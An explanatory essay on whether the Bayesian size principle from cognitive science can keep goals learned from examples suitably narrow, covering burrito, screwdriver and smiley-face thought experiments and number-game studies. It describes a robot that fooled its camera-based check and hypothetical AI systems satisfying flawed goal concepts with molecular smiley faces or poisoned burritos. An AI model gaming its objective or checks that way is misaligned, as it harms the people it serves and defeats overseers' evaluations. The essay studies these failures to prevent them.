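# Can the size principle make learned goal concepts appropriately narrow?

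## What it means for a learned goal to be narrow enough

Engineers often give a machine-learning system its task through examples instead of a written definition. From examples of things that count, and perhaps some that don't, the system forms a concept, which is a rule for sorting everything else into those two groups. If the system then acts to produce things that satisfy the rule, the concept has become its goal, and any mistake in the rule carries over into what the system makes. The size principle is a rule of inference from research on how people learn concepts. When someone picks examples at random from a category, a small category that fits them is more probable than a large one, other things being equal, and its advantage grows with every example. The principle seems relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, where one problem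 is how to get a system to learn a goal that excludes strange and harmful cases without excluding everything new.

### The burrito problem

The usual illustration comes from *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of Arbital's alignment material. In the example, a very capable system, built to carry out limited tasks for its users, has to make a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and it must be safe for a person to eat. The users teach the system by showing it five burritos and five other objects.

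Learning algorithms generally favour simple rules because complex ones tend to fit chance features of the data. A simple rule such as "a tortilla wrapped around a filling made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen" might perfectly separate the five burritos from the five other objects. But it would also accept a burrito full of botulinum toxin, which consists largely of the same elements as beans. Adding "but not poisonous" would make the rule more complex without improving its fit to the examples, because none of the five rejected objects was a poisoned burrito.

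The users could add a bad example, such as a burrito with botulinum marked "no". But the system may still accept a burrito with ricin or radioactive iodine-131. Each bad example rules out one danger, and the users have to think of that danger first.

More examples don't obviously help either. In a comment on *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a 2015 post about teaching values to AI systems, one reader imagined giving a system millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones, and telling it to make something more like the good ones. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would still pass, because it otherwise matches the good burritos and none of the bad ones contains such a robot. All the examples come from the small range of things that people and nature have so far been able to build, while the system can build things far outside that range. The post's author replied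 that a system that first learns good features for describing the world might avoid much of this problem. But the author doubted that a million burrito scans would teach it the feature "safe for humans", and would have trusted it more if it had also observed what happened to the people who ate the burritos.

The rule "only these five exact arrangements of molecules" is at the other extreme. It excludes every poison, but it also excludes a sixth burrito, which the learned goal is supposed to include.

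### Conservative concepts

Yudkowsky calls the thing in between a conservative concept. Arbital defines it as a boundary around the positive examples that is simple and also accepts as few things as possible. In its example, someone has a set of numbers in mind and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it also accepts −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and accepts nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" takes slightly more explaining and accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts four, but it fails because it is a list and not a simple rule.

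The definition's two requirements are in tension, and Arbital doesn't specify how to weigh them. For example, it doesn't specify how much extra complication is worth accepting to exclude 9 and 15, so both middle answers are conservative by this definition.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses screwdrivers to show how a learned concept can be too broad or too narrow. A system receives detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its task is to make screwdrivers. The designers want a "pretty average screwdriver". The simplest concept probably also covers extremely tiny screwdrivers, which the system might make because they may be cheaper and easier to produce. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that an optimiser tends to push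 whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. If the concept were instead as small as possible, it would include only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. Since the system cannot reproduce any of them to the precision of the scan, it would report that it could not make any screwdrivers.

That is more a description of the desired result than a definition, as Taylor and colleagues admit. They write that it is not clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts are a natural kind. One property might unite all the boundaries that people would call sensibly cautious, or people might be recognising a different sort of caution in each case. If there is no common property, no single formula will find the right boundary for both burritos and screwdrivers, and a principle's success on one task is little evidence that it will work on the next. Paul Christiano (2016),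 another alignment researcher, doubted that the notion needed separate work, since a capable learner might take care of it unaided.

### The smiling faces

An older example shows why the ability to tell things apart is not enough to make a learned goal narrow. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system with such a goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces, which would satisfy a simple concept of "smile" and take far less matter to make than smiling people. Hibbard (2006) replied on a mailing list that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and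 that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two things apart is a separate problem from knowing which side of a boundary they belong on. Suppose the training data contain three smiles labeled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled "no". The system is then shown a fourth smile and a molecular smiley face. One rule labels only the smile "yes", another labels the molecule "yes" too, and both rules fit all the training data. The system may be able to see that the molecule is not a human face and still have no evidence that the label "yes" had to do with humans.

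This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that getting a narrow enough goal depends entirely on what makes a learner pick one fitting rule over another. A learner that favoured narrow rules might arrive at smiles on actual human heads belonging to people who feel pleasure. Arbital claims only that this comes closer to the intended goal. Narrowing a concept also does not repair it if it was about the wrong thing from the start. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a system with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

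The system also has to draw its boundary around the objects that caused the photographs, rather than around the photographs themselves. A wholesome burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical photographs, so a narrow concept of burrito photographs gives no protection. The comments on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* include a small real example. The roboticist Chelsea Finn had described a robot that her group trained to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to bring that about. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

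### Hypotheses, priors and likelihoods

Probability theory can precisely describe how a learner chooses among rules. Each rule the learner can consider is a hypothesis, and together these rules make up its hypothesis space. The extension of a concept is the set of all things that fall under it. The extension of "primes from 3 to 19" is seven numbers, while the extension of "filled tortilla" is every arrangement of matter that would qualify, most of which nobody has made or will make. A positive example is an item the teacher marks as belonging to the concept, and a negative example is one the teacher marks as not belonging.

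A vast number of hypotheses fit any realistic set of examples. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* illustrates this with black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. Every way of sorting those images into "yes" and "no" is a possible concept, so there are 2 to the power of 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible concepts. The examples rule out most of these but still leave far too many to identify a single one.

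A Bayesian learner deals with this by giving each hypothesis a probability. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the learner sees the examples, and designers commonly set it higher for simpler hypotheses. The likelihood is the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the learner sees the examples. The learner calculates it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to add up to 1.

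Suppose a learner has two hypotheses, with invented prior probabilities. "Any filled tortilla" is simpler and has a prior of 0.75, while "any filled tortilla that is safe to eat" has a prior of 0.25. The learner then sees five burritos, all safe to eat. If the likelihood depends only on whether a hypothesis labels the examples correctly, it is 1 for both, and the posteriors stay at 0.75 and 0.25 however many safe burritos the learner sees. Suppose instead that the five examples are six times as probable under the "safe" hypothesis. The products are then 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which rescale to one third and two thirds, so the narrower concept is now more probable.

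A single poisoned burrito labeled "no" would have ruled out the broad hypothesis, but nobody thought to supply one. Solving the burrito problem therefore requires a good reason for the likelihood to shift toward the narrower hypothesis when all the examples happen to be safe.

### Two ways to be wrong

A learned concept can include something it shouldn't, such as the poisoned burrito (a false acceptance), or exclude something it should include, such as a good sixth burrito that matches none of the first five molecule for molecule (a false refusal).

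Penalising false acceptances heavily does not ensure that an ordinary classifier learns a narrow enough concept, because training can only penalise errors on the labelled examples. A reader of the Arbital page proposed a formula that weights the rate of false acceptances a hundred times as heavily as the rate of false refusals and adds a term for simplicity. But if the labelled examples include no poisoned burritos, accepting poisoned burritos adds nothing to the penalty, however large the weight. According to Arbital, the underlying problem is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways that the people who chose them don't know about.

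For the same reason, a good score on held-out examples is weak evidence that a learned goal is narrow enough. *Conservative classifiers* (Taylor, 2015) notes that the standard guarantees of learning theory apply only when the cases a classifier meets in use come from the same distribution as its training cases. A classifier trained on everyday moral dilemmas therefore has no guarantee of correctly judging whether to tile the universe with smiley faces.

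False refusals do less harm than false acceptances, at least for a system that makes things. Because the system chooses what to make, a concept that refuses 99 good burritos in 100 does little harm if the system can make the hundredth. Sharma and Sun, in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, describe a similar asymmetry in hiring, where an employer publishes a test cutoff without knowing the true standard for the job. If the cutoff is too low, applicants improve just enough to meet it and are still unqualified. If it is somewhat too high, the qualified applicants improve until they meet it, so the employer loses none of them.

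The argument breaks down when nothing the system can make is acceptable. Taylor (2015), in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, saw this risk in a scheme that measured how unusual a new burrito was compared with the training burritos. Any new way of making burritos yields burritos that the old ways would rarely have produced, so the system could end up paralysed. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, gives an example of total paralysis, which he calls contrived. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in all the food that went into the training burritos. By the time the system has to cook, the level has dropped back, and no burrito it can make qualifies. Armstrong adds that if the training burritos sometimes contained bits of tin foil, so that a little metal is permissible, then a burrito full of nanomachines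 that filter out ordinary carbon could count as more natural than a plain one. Taylor objected that the nanomachines would themselves be very unnatural, and Armstrong conceded that a better example might exist. Still, the case suggests that refusing too much is not always the safer error, because it can leave only bizarre options open.

A method for learning narrow goals therefore has to keep false acceptances rare, even in cases that nobody foresaw. It can wrongly refuse some good options, as long as it still accepts something ordinary that the system can make. It also has to learn mostly from positive examples, because people can easily supply good burritos but can't supply an example of every bad one. In *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum remarked that psychologists and machine-learning researchers had both relatively neglected learning from a few positive examples,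 although children do it all the time. The theory is still unsettled. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees samples only from inside the concept and then has to perform on cases from both inside and outside it.

The size principle looks like a candidate because it penalizes a hypothesis for everything it accepts beyond the examples, so several wholesome burritos count as evidence against "any filled tortilla" even if nobody mentions poison. The prior can give low probability to a bare list of the five example burritos, which is the smallest hypothesis but far from the simplest. This argument assumes that the examples are a random sample of the true concept, which Taylor judged too strong an assumption for burritos in 2015.

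## The size principle and how it follows from sampling

Whether five wholesome burritos count as evidence against "any filled tortilla" depends on how the users got them. Under strong sampling, the users pick the five at random from all the things that count as the goal, so the more things count, the smaller the chance of getting those particular five. Under weak sampling, the users take five items that happen to be nearby and then check whether each one counts. The size principle doesn't follow in this case, because the chance of picking those five doesn't depend on how many things count.

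### From random draws to a likelihood

Suppose a concept has 50 members and a teacher picks one at random, with the same chance for each. Any particular member has probability 1/50. If the teacher then picks again from all 50, independently of the first pick, any particular pair in a particular order has probability 1/50 × 1/50. For n picks the probability is (1/50)<sup>n</sup>. So if a hypothesis contains all n examples, its likelihood is

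1 / size<sup>n</sup>

where "size" is the number of members. If it leaves out even one example, its likelihood is 0. This is the size principle. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, explains it as a matter of fixed supply: each hypothesis has a total probability of 1 to spread over its members, so a larger hypothesis has less for each.

The standard illustration is a guessing game with the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Someone has a concept in mind and gives four random examples of it: 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" has seven members in this range (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and "even numbers" has 50. After the first example the likelihoods are 1/7 and 1/50, a ratio of about 7 in favour of the powers of two. Each further example multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so it is about 51 after two examples, 364 after three and 2,600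 after four. Only six of the 50 even numbers are powers of two, so if the concept were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence for four random picks all to land on those six.

Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, puts the final ratio at almost 5,000 because he leaves out the number 1 and counts only six powers of two. Both figures overwhelmingly favour the same hypothesis. But leaving out one member nearly doubles the ratio after four examples, so the ratio could be unreliable for concepts whose members are harder to count than numbers.

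The formula also assumes the teacher may pick the same number twice. If the teacher never repeats an example, the four picks have probability 1/(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) under "powers of two" and 1/(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) under "even numbers". The ratio is then about 6,600, so ruling out repeats strengthens the preference for the smaller concept.

None of this eliminates "even numbers", because all four examples are even, as any further powers of two would be. The hypothesis only becomes less probable, and its final probability depends on its prior probability. Suppose the learner initially considered "even numbers" 100 times as probable as "powers of two". After the single example 16, "even numbers" is still 14 times as probable. After all four examples, "powers of two" is 26 times as probable as "even numbers".

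Under the size principle, the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples always has the highest likelihood, even if it is too narrow. "Powers of two except 32" has six members and fits the four examples, so its likelihood is almost twice that of "powers of two". The likelihood of the bare list "2, 8, 16 and 64" is about 9 times that of "powers of two". Only a low prior can offset this advantage, but further positive examples can rule out a hypothesis that is too narrow, whereas they can only make one that is too broad less and less probable. If the concept really is "powers of two", the chance that 32 fails to appear in 15 random picks is about 10%, and "powers of two except 32" is ruled out as soon as 32 appears.

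By the same arithmetic, random sampling would produce the invented factor of six in the earlier burrito calculation if about 70% of all filled tortillas were safe, because (1/0.7)<sup>5</sup> is about 6. If only a tenth were safe, the factor would be 100,000, and even a strong prior preference for the simpler rule would hardly matter. But it is hard to say what fraction of all possible filled tortillas is safe.

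### Averaging over the hypotheses that remain

A learner with several surviving hypotheses can use all of them to judge a new item instead of choosing one. It adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that contain the item. This sum is the generalization probability, and the procedure is called hypothesis averaging.

An online course text, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, works through a small case with the numbers 1 to 30 and seven rules that start out equally probable. The learner sees the number 10. Four rules contain it: "multiples of 10" (three members), "numbers 1 to 10" (ten), "even numbers" (fifteen) and "all numbers" (thirty). Under the size principle, their posteriors are about 0.63, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.06. The number 20 belongs to three of these rules and gets a generalization probability of 0.81, compared with 0.38 for 2 and 0.25 for 7. The number 25 belongs only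 to "all numbers", so it gets 0.06.

Then the learner sees 20 and 30 as well. "Multiples of 10" rises to 0.99, and 2, 7 and 25 all drop below 0.01. The learner has used the same procedure both times, but its judgments have changed from graded to nearly yes-or-no. Each hypothesis either includes a number or excludes it. Averaging many different hypotheses with similar probabilities gives graded judgments, but when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, the average nearly matches that hypothesis. In his doctoral thesis, Tenenbaum used this to account for two kinds of generalization that psychologists had often treated as separate processes, one based on similarity to known examples and the other on rules.

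Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* explains that how quickly a concept's boundary sharpens depends on the competing hypotheses. With 16, 8, 2 and 64, the next serious alternative to "powers of two" is several times larger, so the four examples favour "powers of two" by a factor of 2,600. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple arithmetical rule fits, and the best candidates are ranges such as "16 to 23" and "15 to 24". These have eight and ten members, so the four examples favour the smaller range by a factor of only 2.4. Many other ranges fit about as well, so the boundary stays blurred.

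Goals probably contain both kinds of boundary. If the only plausible hypotheses about burritos were "safe" and "safe or poisoned", and the second were much larger, a handful of examples would separate them. The permissible amount of salt is more like the ranges, because another hypothesis always allows slightly more, and a few examples provide little evidence against it.

Hypothesis averaging also differs from the similar-looking method of estimating how common each kind of item is among the examples and rejecting whatever falls below a threshold. Tenenbaum points out that a suitable threshold can vary by many orders of magnitude from one concept to another, so the learner needs negative examples to set it. The scheme of measuring how unusual a new burrito is has this problem. A system also needs a cutoff to act on a generalization probability, but that cutoff means the same thing for every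 concept. If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the learner should accept an item only when its generalization probability is above 0.99.

### How far the boundary lies beyond the examples

When the hypotheses are ranges on a continuous scale, we can calculate exactly how a boundary tightens. Suppose a learner sees the cholesterol levels of n healthy people and wants to know which other levels are healthy. Each hypothesis is an interval. Its size is its length s, and its likelihood is 1/s<sup>n</sup>.

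The learner also needs a prior. Tenenbaum considers one for a learner that has no idea where the interval is or how long it is. All locations are equally probable, and the prior for length s is proportional to 1/s. This prior is scale-free, meaning that it doesn't depend on the units of length. For example, a length between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 10 and 20.

Let r be the range of the examples, meaning the distance from the lowest to the highest. Murphy derives the generalization probability in steps that come down to counting intervals:

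1. An interval of length s can contain all the examples only if s is at least r. It then has s − r of room to slide up or down without losing any of them.
2. The combined weight of all intervals of length s is therefore (s − r), times the prior 1/s, times the likelihood 1/s<sup>n</sup>, which comes to (s − r)/s<sup>n+1</sup>.
3. Adding up these weights for every length from r to infinity gives 1/[n(n − 1)r<sup>n−1</sup>].
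4. Now take a new item at a distance d outside the examples. An interval that contains the item as well as the examples has to cover a range of r + d. The combined weight of these intervals is the same expression with r + d in place of r.
5. The generalization probability is the second total divided by the first, which simplifies to (1 + d/r)<sup>−(n−1)</sup>.

An item within the range of the examples has a probability of 1, because every interval that contains all the examples also contains that item. With only one example, the range is zero and the formula is undefined. Murphy finds this reasonable, since a learner with one point and no prior information has no basis for judging the interval's length.

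The 50% boundary is the distance at which a new item is as likely to be in the concept as out of it. The table gives this distance for several numbers of examples. It also gives the probability that an item is in the concept when it is slightly outside the range and when it is far outside.

| Examples | 50% boundary, measured from the nearest example | Probability at a distance of 0.1r | Probability at a distance of r |
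|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | r | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.41r | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.15r | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.014r | 0.009 | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

If the healthy readings run from 180 to 200, for example, the boundary is 20 units beyond them on each side with two readings, 3 units with six, and 0.3 units with 50. As examples accumulate, distant items quickly become very improbable, but the boundary moves in slowly. Once there are more than a few examples, its distance from them is roughly 0.7r/n, and it takes about 71 examples to reduce that distance to 1% of the range.

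With only a few examples, even distant items keep some probability of belonging to the concept. If an item's distance from the examples is nine times their range, its probability is 1/10 after two examples, 1/100 after three, and 1/100,000 after six.

With several measurements, the formula multiplies one such factor for each. If healthy levels depend on both cholesterol and insulin, the hypotheses are rectangles, and the probability is 1/[(1 + d<sub>1</sub>/r<sub>1</sub>)(1 + d<sub>2</sub>/r<sub>2</sub>)]<sup>n−1</sup>. Each distance is divided by the range of the examples on the same measurement, so the learner generalizes further on measurements where the examples varied a lot. It generalizes little on a measurement where they hardly varied, because a tall, wide rectangle would be unlikely to produce examples bunched into a narrow strip.

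For a learned goal, this strictness is both useful and risky. If the example burritos vary in weight but all have almost the same tiny amount of toxin, the learner will tolerate a heavier burrito and reject one with much more toxin. It doesn't need to know that toxin is poisonous, but toxin must be one of its measurements. The same calculation also counts against Armstrong's radioactive burrito. Suppose six example burritos have carbon-14 levels that differ by at most 0.1 units, and every burrito the system can now make is 0.2 units below the lowest of them. The generalization probability for these new burritos is at most 3<sup>−5</sup>, or 1 in 243, although the difference is harmless. The formula uses only distances and ranges, so it treats a harmless constant the same as a vital one unless the prior distinguishes them.

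### The smallest hypothesis, and weak sampling

Two older methods each leave out part of this calculation. The first, which Tenenbaum calls MIN, accepts exactly what falls inside the smallest hypothesis that contains all the positive examples. This amounts to choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood and ignoring the prior and all other hypotheses.

In the guessing game, as Murphy shows, the smallest natural rule that contains 16 is "powers of four", so after that one example MIN excludes 8 and 32. If 8 is the next example, MIN has to widen its concept to "powers of two". MIN's concept can only stay the same or grow as examples accumulate, whereas hypothesis averaging starts with a broad spread of possibilities and narrows it. Given enough examples, the two methods agree.

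Tenenbaum considers MIN far too conservative as an account of how people generalize from a few examples, but that isn't obviously a fault in a system that makes things. If the true concept is an interval, the smallest interval around the examples always lies inside it, so MIN makes no false acceptances, only false refusals. On average, MIN's interval covers only a third of the true one with two random examples, five sevenths with six, and about 96% with 50. Even a third might be enough for a system that only needs something acceptable to make.

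But MIN is safe here only because every hypothesis is an interval. If the hypothesis space also contains bare lists, the smallest consistent hypothesis is the list of examples, and MIN is then like the system that could recognise 10,000 scanned screwdrivers but could not make any. An averaging learner can be nearly as cautious without selecting the smallest hypothesis. With the scale-free prior and a cutoff of 0.99, it accepts items only up to 0.01r beyond the range of two examples, and up to 0.002r beyond the range of six.

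The second method keeps the averaging but drops the size principle. Tenenbaum calls it weak Bayes, and it follows from weak sampling. Every hypothesis that fits the examples has a likelihood of 1, whatever its size, so the examples can rule out hypotheses but can't change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

Murphy illustrates the result with the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 and three equally weighted hypotheses: "powers of two", "even numbers" and all the numbers in the game. A weak learner, which doesn't apply the size principle, gives 88 a generalization probability of 2/3 because it belongs to two of the three hypotheses, and gives 87 a probability of 1/3 because it belongs to one. Seeing a hundred more powers of two would change neither figure. If the learner applies the size principle to the same hypotheses, the four examples reduce the probability to about 1 in 2,450 for 88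 and about 1 in 42,000 for 87. A better prior would give the weak learner a better starting point, but its judgments still wouldn't converge on the true concept.

On a continuous scale, weak Bayes depends entirely on the prior. Tenenbaum's second prior assumes that the learner knows roughly how long intervals of this kind tend to be. If their expected length is σ, the prior for an interval of length s is proportional to e<sup>−s/σ</sup>, and weak Bayes gives an item at distance d a generalization probability of e<sup>−d/σ</sup>. Neither the number of examples nor their range appears in this formula, so the 50% boundary stays at 0.69σ beyond the examples however many the learner sees. The result is worse with the scale-free prior, because arbitrarily long intervals fit the examples as well as short ones do and their combined weight is unbounded. The generalization probability therefore approaches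 1 at every distance. This is the burrito problem in its simplest form, since positive examples alone place no upper limit on the concept.

Weak Bayes is still the right model when the learner, or some process unrelated to the concept, chooses the items and a teacher then labels them. If somebody sorts a large collection of objects into "burrito" and "not burrito", for example, this could describe the data better than strong sampling does.

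The weak version came first, in a theory of generalization that the psychologist Roger Shepard set out in 1987. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises it. In experiments, the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them, which researchers reconstruct from people's or animals' responses. Shepard showed that this curve follows if the learner assumes that the familiar stimulus lies in a "consequential region", a set of stimuli with the same consequence, and averages over the region's possible locations, sizes and shapes. Machine-learning researchers independently developed a similar method of averaging over hypotheses. Tenenbaum added the assumption that the examples are a random sample from the region, which makes their number and spread informative. In 2001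 he and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's theory to several examples at once and to things, such as numbers, that don't have to be points in a space. Stephen Muggleton, who worked on programs that learn logical rules, had independently proposed similar principles for learning grammars from positive examples only.

### The rectangle experiment

Tenenbaum compared these models in an experiment with six people. Each person saw dots on a computer screen, which the instructions described as randomly chosen examples of healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. They saw no examples of unhealthy levels. The healthy levels formed a rectangle, and participants clicked with the mouse to guess it as closely as possible.

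Each trial showed 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 50 dots in a window 24 units wide. The dots spanned 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 units horizontally, and one of the same six distances vertically. Each person saw every combination once, in random order, for a total of 216 trials. Before these, each person did 24 practice trials and saw the true rectangle after each guess. Tenenbaum thought the practice was unlikely to have taught them a particular way of guessing, because the true rectangles varied a great deal and rarely matched the best guess under any of the theories.

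On average, people drew their rectangles further beyond the dots when the dots covered a wider range, and closer to the dots when there were more of them. The range also made a large difference when there were only a few dots, but much less when there were many. The size principle predicts all three results.

The other two models can't produce this pattern. MIN always draws the rectangle exactly around the dots, so its margin is zero. Weak Bayes has a margin, but it stays the same whether there are two dots or 50, and whether they span a quarter of a unit or eight units.

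Tenenbaum's model reproduced the general pattern with either prior, which suggests that the pattern came mostly from the size principle. The priors differed in how well they matched the details. With two dots 8 units apart, the scale-free formula puts the 50% boundary another 8 units out on each side, which fills the entire 24-unit window. People's margins grew more slowly with the range than the formula predicts, presumably because they could see that no rectangle was bigger than the screen.

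The expected-size prior accounts for this. It roughly multiplies the scale-free result by e<sup>−d/σ</sup>. With σ set to 5 units, the margin in the same case is only about 2.2 units. Tenenbaum reports an excellent fit to the average data with this value. But he chose σ to suit the task, so the close fit is weaker evidence than the failure of the other two models, which no choice of σ could fix.

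The experiment tested only six people, and averaging their guesses could hide differences between them. The instructions also told them that the concept was a rectangle and that the dots were a random sample from it, which learners normally have to work out or assume. The results are therefore good evidence that people draw roughly the right conclusion from random sampling when they believe it occurred, but they can't show whether people would assume random sampling without being told.

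## The number game in people and language models

The people in the rectangle experiment knew that the concept was a rectangle. A learner that gets its goal from examples usually also has to work out what kind of concept it is learning. Psychologists test this with the number game. A computer program produces some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. People see a few of them and judge which others the program is likely to produce, without being told whether it follows an arithmetical rule, such as "multiples of 10", or picks from a range, such as "50 to 60". Researchers have recently given the game to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text.

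### Tenenbaum's experiment

Eight people took part in Tenenbaum's original experiment. After seeing only 60, they gave many other numbers similar and fairly low ratings. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they gave high ratings to multiples of 10 and very low ones to everything else. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, their ratings were highest for numbers close to the examples and fell gradually with distance.

The size principle explains the sharp boundary. The numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30 favour "multiples of 10", which has ten members, over "multiples of 5", which has twenty, by a factor of 16. They favour it over "even numbers" by a factor of 625.

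Tenenbaum's Bayesian model has about 5,000 hypotheses. Nearly all are ranges, because there are 5,050 possible ranges between 1 and 100. Only a few dozen are arithmetical rules. The standard version splits the prior probability equally between the rules as a group and the ranges as a group, so any one rule starts out far more probable than a typical range.

### How narrow people's concepts are

Judgments from eight people on some carefully chosen examples can show that the pattern exists, but not how closely people follow the size principle in general. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) collected a much larger set of judgments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* contains 272,700 yes-or-no answers from 606 people. It covers 255 sets of one to four examples, with 100 questions about each set,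 one for every number in the game, and about 11 answers per question.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) explain in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* that the example sets came from 79 concepts. Each concept applied a function, such as 2<sup>n</sup> + 1, to a group of numbers like the evens or the primes. Although the concepts were arithmetical, people often accepted numbers just because they were close to the examples.

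In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) used these data to test how strongly people favour small concepts. For each set of examples, they compared the numbers that most people accepted with each rule that fitted the set. For instance, 93, 43, 83 and 53 fit both "odd numbers" and "numbers ending in 3". People strongly favoured the second rule, which covers a fifth as many numbers.

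People's answers generally matched the smallest rule more closely when the set had more examples, as the size principle predicts. But they matched it less closely than the answers of a Bayesian model that applied the principle exactly. Across all the sets compared, the majority of people said yes to 24% of the numbers, while the Bayesian model said yes to 12%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Padmanabhan and colleagues used 33 arithmetical rules and no ranges. If someone saw 52, 57 and 55 and accepted 54 because it lies between them, the comparison had no hypothesis under which that answer would count as correct. The effect of extra examples is also hard to isolate in these data, because the larger sets were not made by adding to the smaller ones, so people who saw four examples usually saw different numbers as well as more of them.

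Bazigaran and Sohn kept the ranges and tested the Bayesian model without the size principle. They scored each version of the model by its divergence from people's answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). The standard version scored 0.36. A version in which every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same likelihood, as in weak Bayes, scored 0.33. The best-fitting version, which includes the size principle, scored 0.30.

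These scores could count for or against the size principle, depending on the other settings of the version without it. The best-fitting version gives rules 90% of the prior probability instead of half, and allows for a 15% chance that an example is noise. Removing the principle improved the fit slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33, if the version without it had the standard settings, but made the fit slightly worse, from 0.30 to 0.33, if it had the best-fitting ones. Bazigaran and Sohn say only that the version without the principle has fixed parameters, and their appendix doesn't give the values. The scores also average over sets of one to four examples, although the size principle should matter most for the larger sets.

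Other changes to the model had much larger effects. When it used only the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, its divergence from people rose to 0.60. When it also ignored the prior and used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood (Tenenbaum's MIN), the divergence was 0.66. These data are therefore much better evidence that people consider several hypotheses at once than that they weigh them by size.

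### Whether priors explain the gap

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) tried to find out what the Bayesian model was missing. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models use, to imitate Tenenbaum's model. They trained it further on people's answers to 178 of the example sets and tested it on 51 others. The Bayesian model's predictions for these new sets had a correlation of 0.66 with the share of people who said yes, while the tuned network's had a correlation of 0.81. The typical error fell from about 30 percentage points to 15.

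One of the new sets was 66 and 78. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. This difference comes almost entirely from the sizes of the two rules. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, so two examples favour the smaller rule by a factor of about 10. But people leaned towards "even numbers", and the tuned network's answers corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on that rule.

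An obvious explanation is that "multiples of 6" is less likely to occur to people than "even numbers", so it has a lower prior. Someone could follow the size principle exactly and still favour "even numbers" if they initially considered it 20 times as probable as "multiples of 6". After seeing 66 and 78, they would still favour "even numbers" by about 2 to 1. After two more multiples of 6, they would favour "multiples of 6" by almost 5 to 1. On this account, people reason as the theory says they should and need only a few more examples to prefer the narrower concept.

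Lake and colleagues tested this by letting the Bayesian model learn a new prior for each of its 5,084 hypotheses from people's answers. The correlation on new sets rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they also let the model learn how probable each number is under each hypothesis and allowed a number to belong partly to a hypothesis.

The set 8, 80 and 48 shows why new priors weren't enough. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior of 0.89. The tuned network's answers were closer to people's and looked like a mixture of "multiples of 8" (0.26), "numbers ending in 8" (0.24), "even numbers" (0.17) and other rules. Because 80 doesn't end in 8, the Bayesian model rules out "numbers ending in 8" however high that rule's prior is. People also accepted the other numbers in the eighties, which neither the Bayesian model nor the tuned network predicted. Apparently people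 sometimes accept a number because it resembles one or two of the examples, even if no single rule covers them all.

The likelihood therefore seems to explain more of the gap than the priors do. People may still take size into account, because in the version that reached 0.78, each hypothesis still spreads a total probability of 1 over its numbers, which is the reasoning behind the size principle. That version drops the assumptions that a concept has a sharp boundary and that all its members are equally likely to appear as examples.

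Lake and colleagues also mention an informal test that let the model make all its posteriors flatter or sharper, which changed little. This adjustment should have helped if people were applying a weaker size principle to the same sharp-edged hypotheses. None of this is conclusive. The answers to 178 sets may be too few to learn 5,084 priors well, and the version with free likelihoods has more than 518,000 adjustable parameters, so it could reproduce the results that many different explanations predict. People may also have followed different rules, which the averages would hide.

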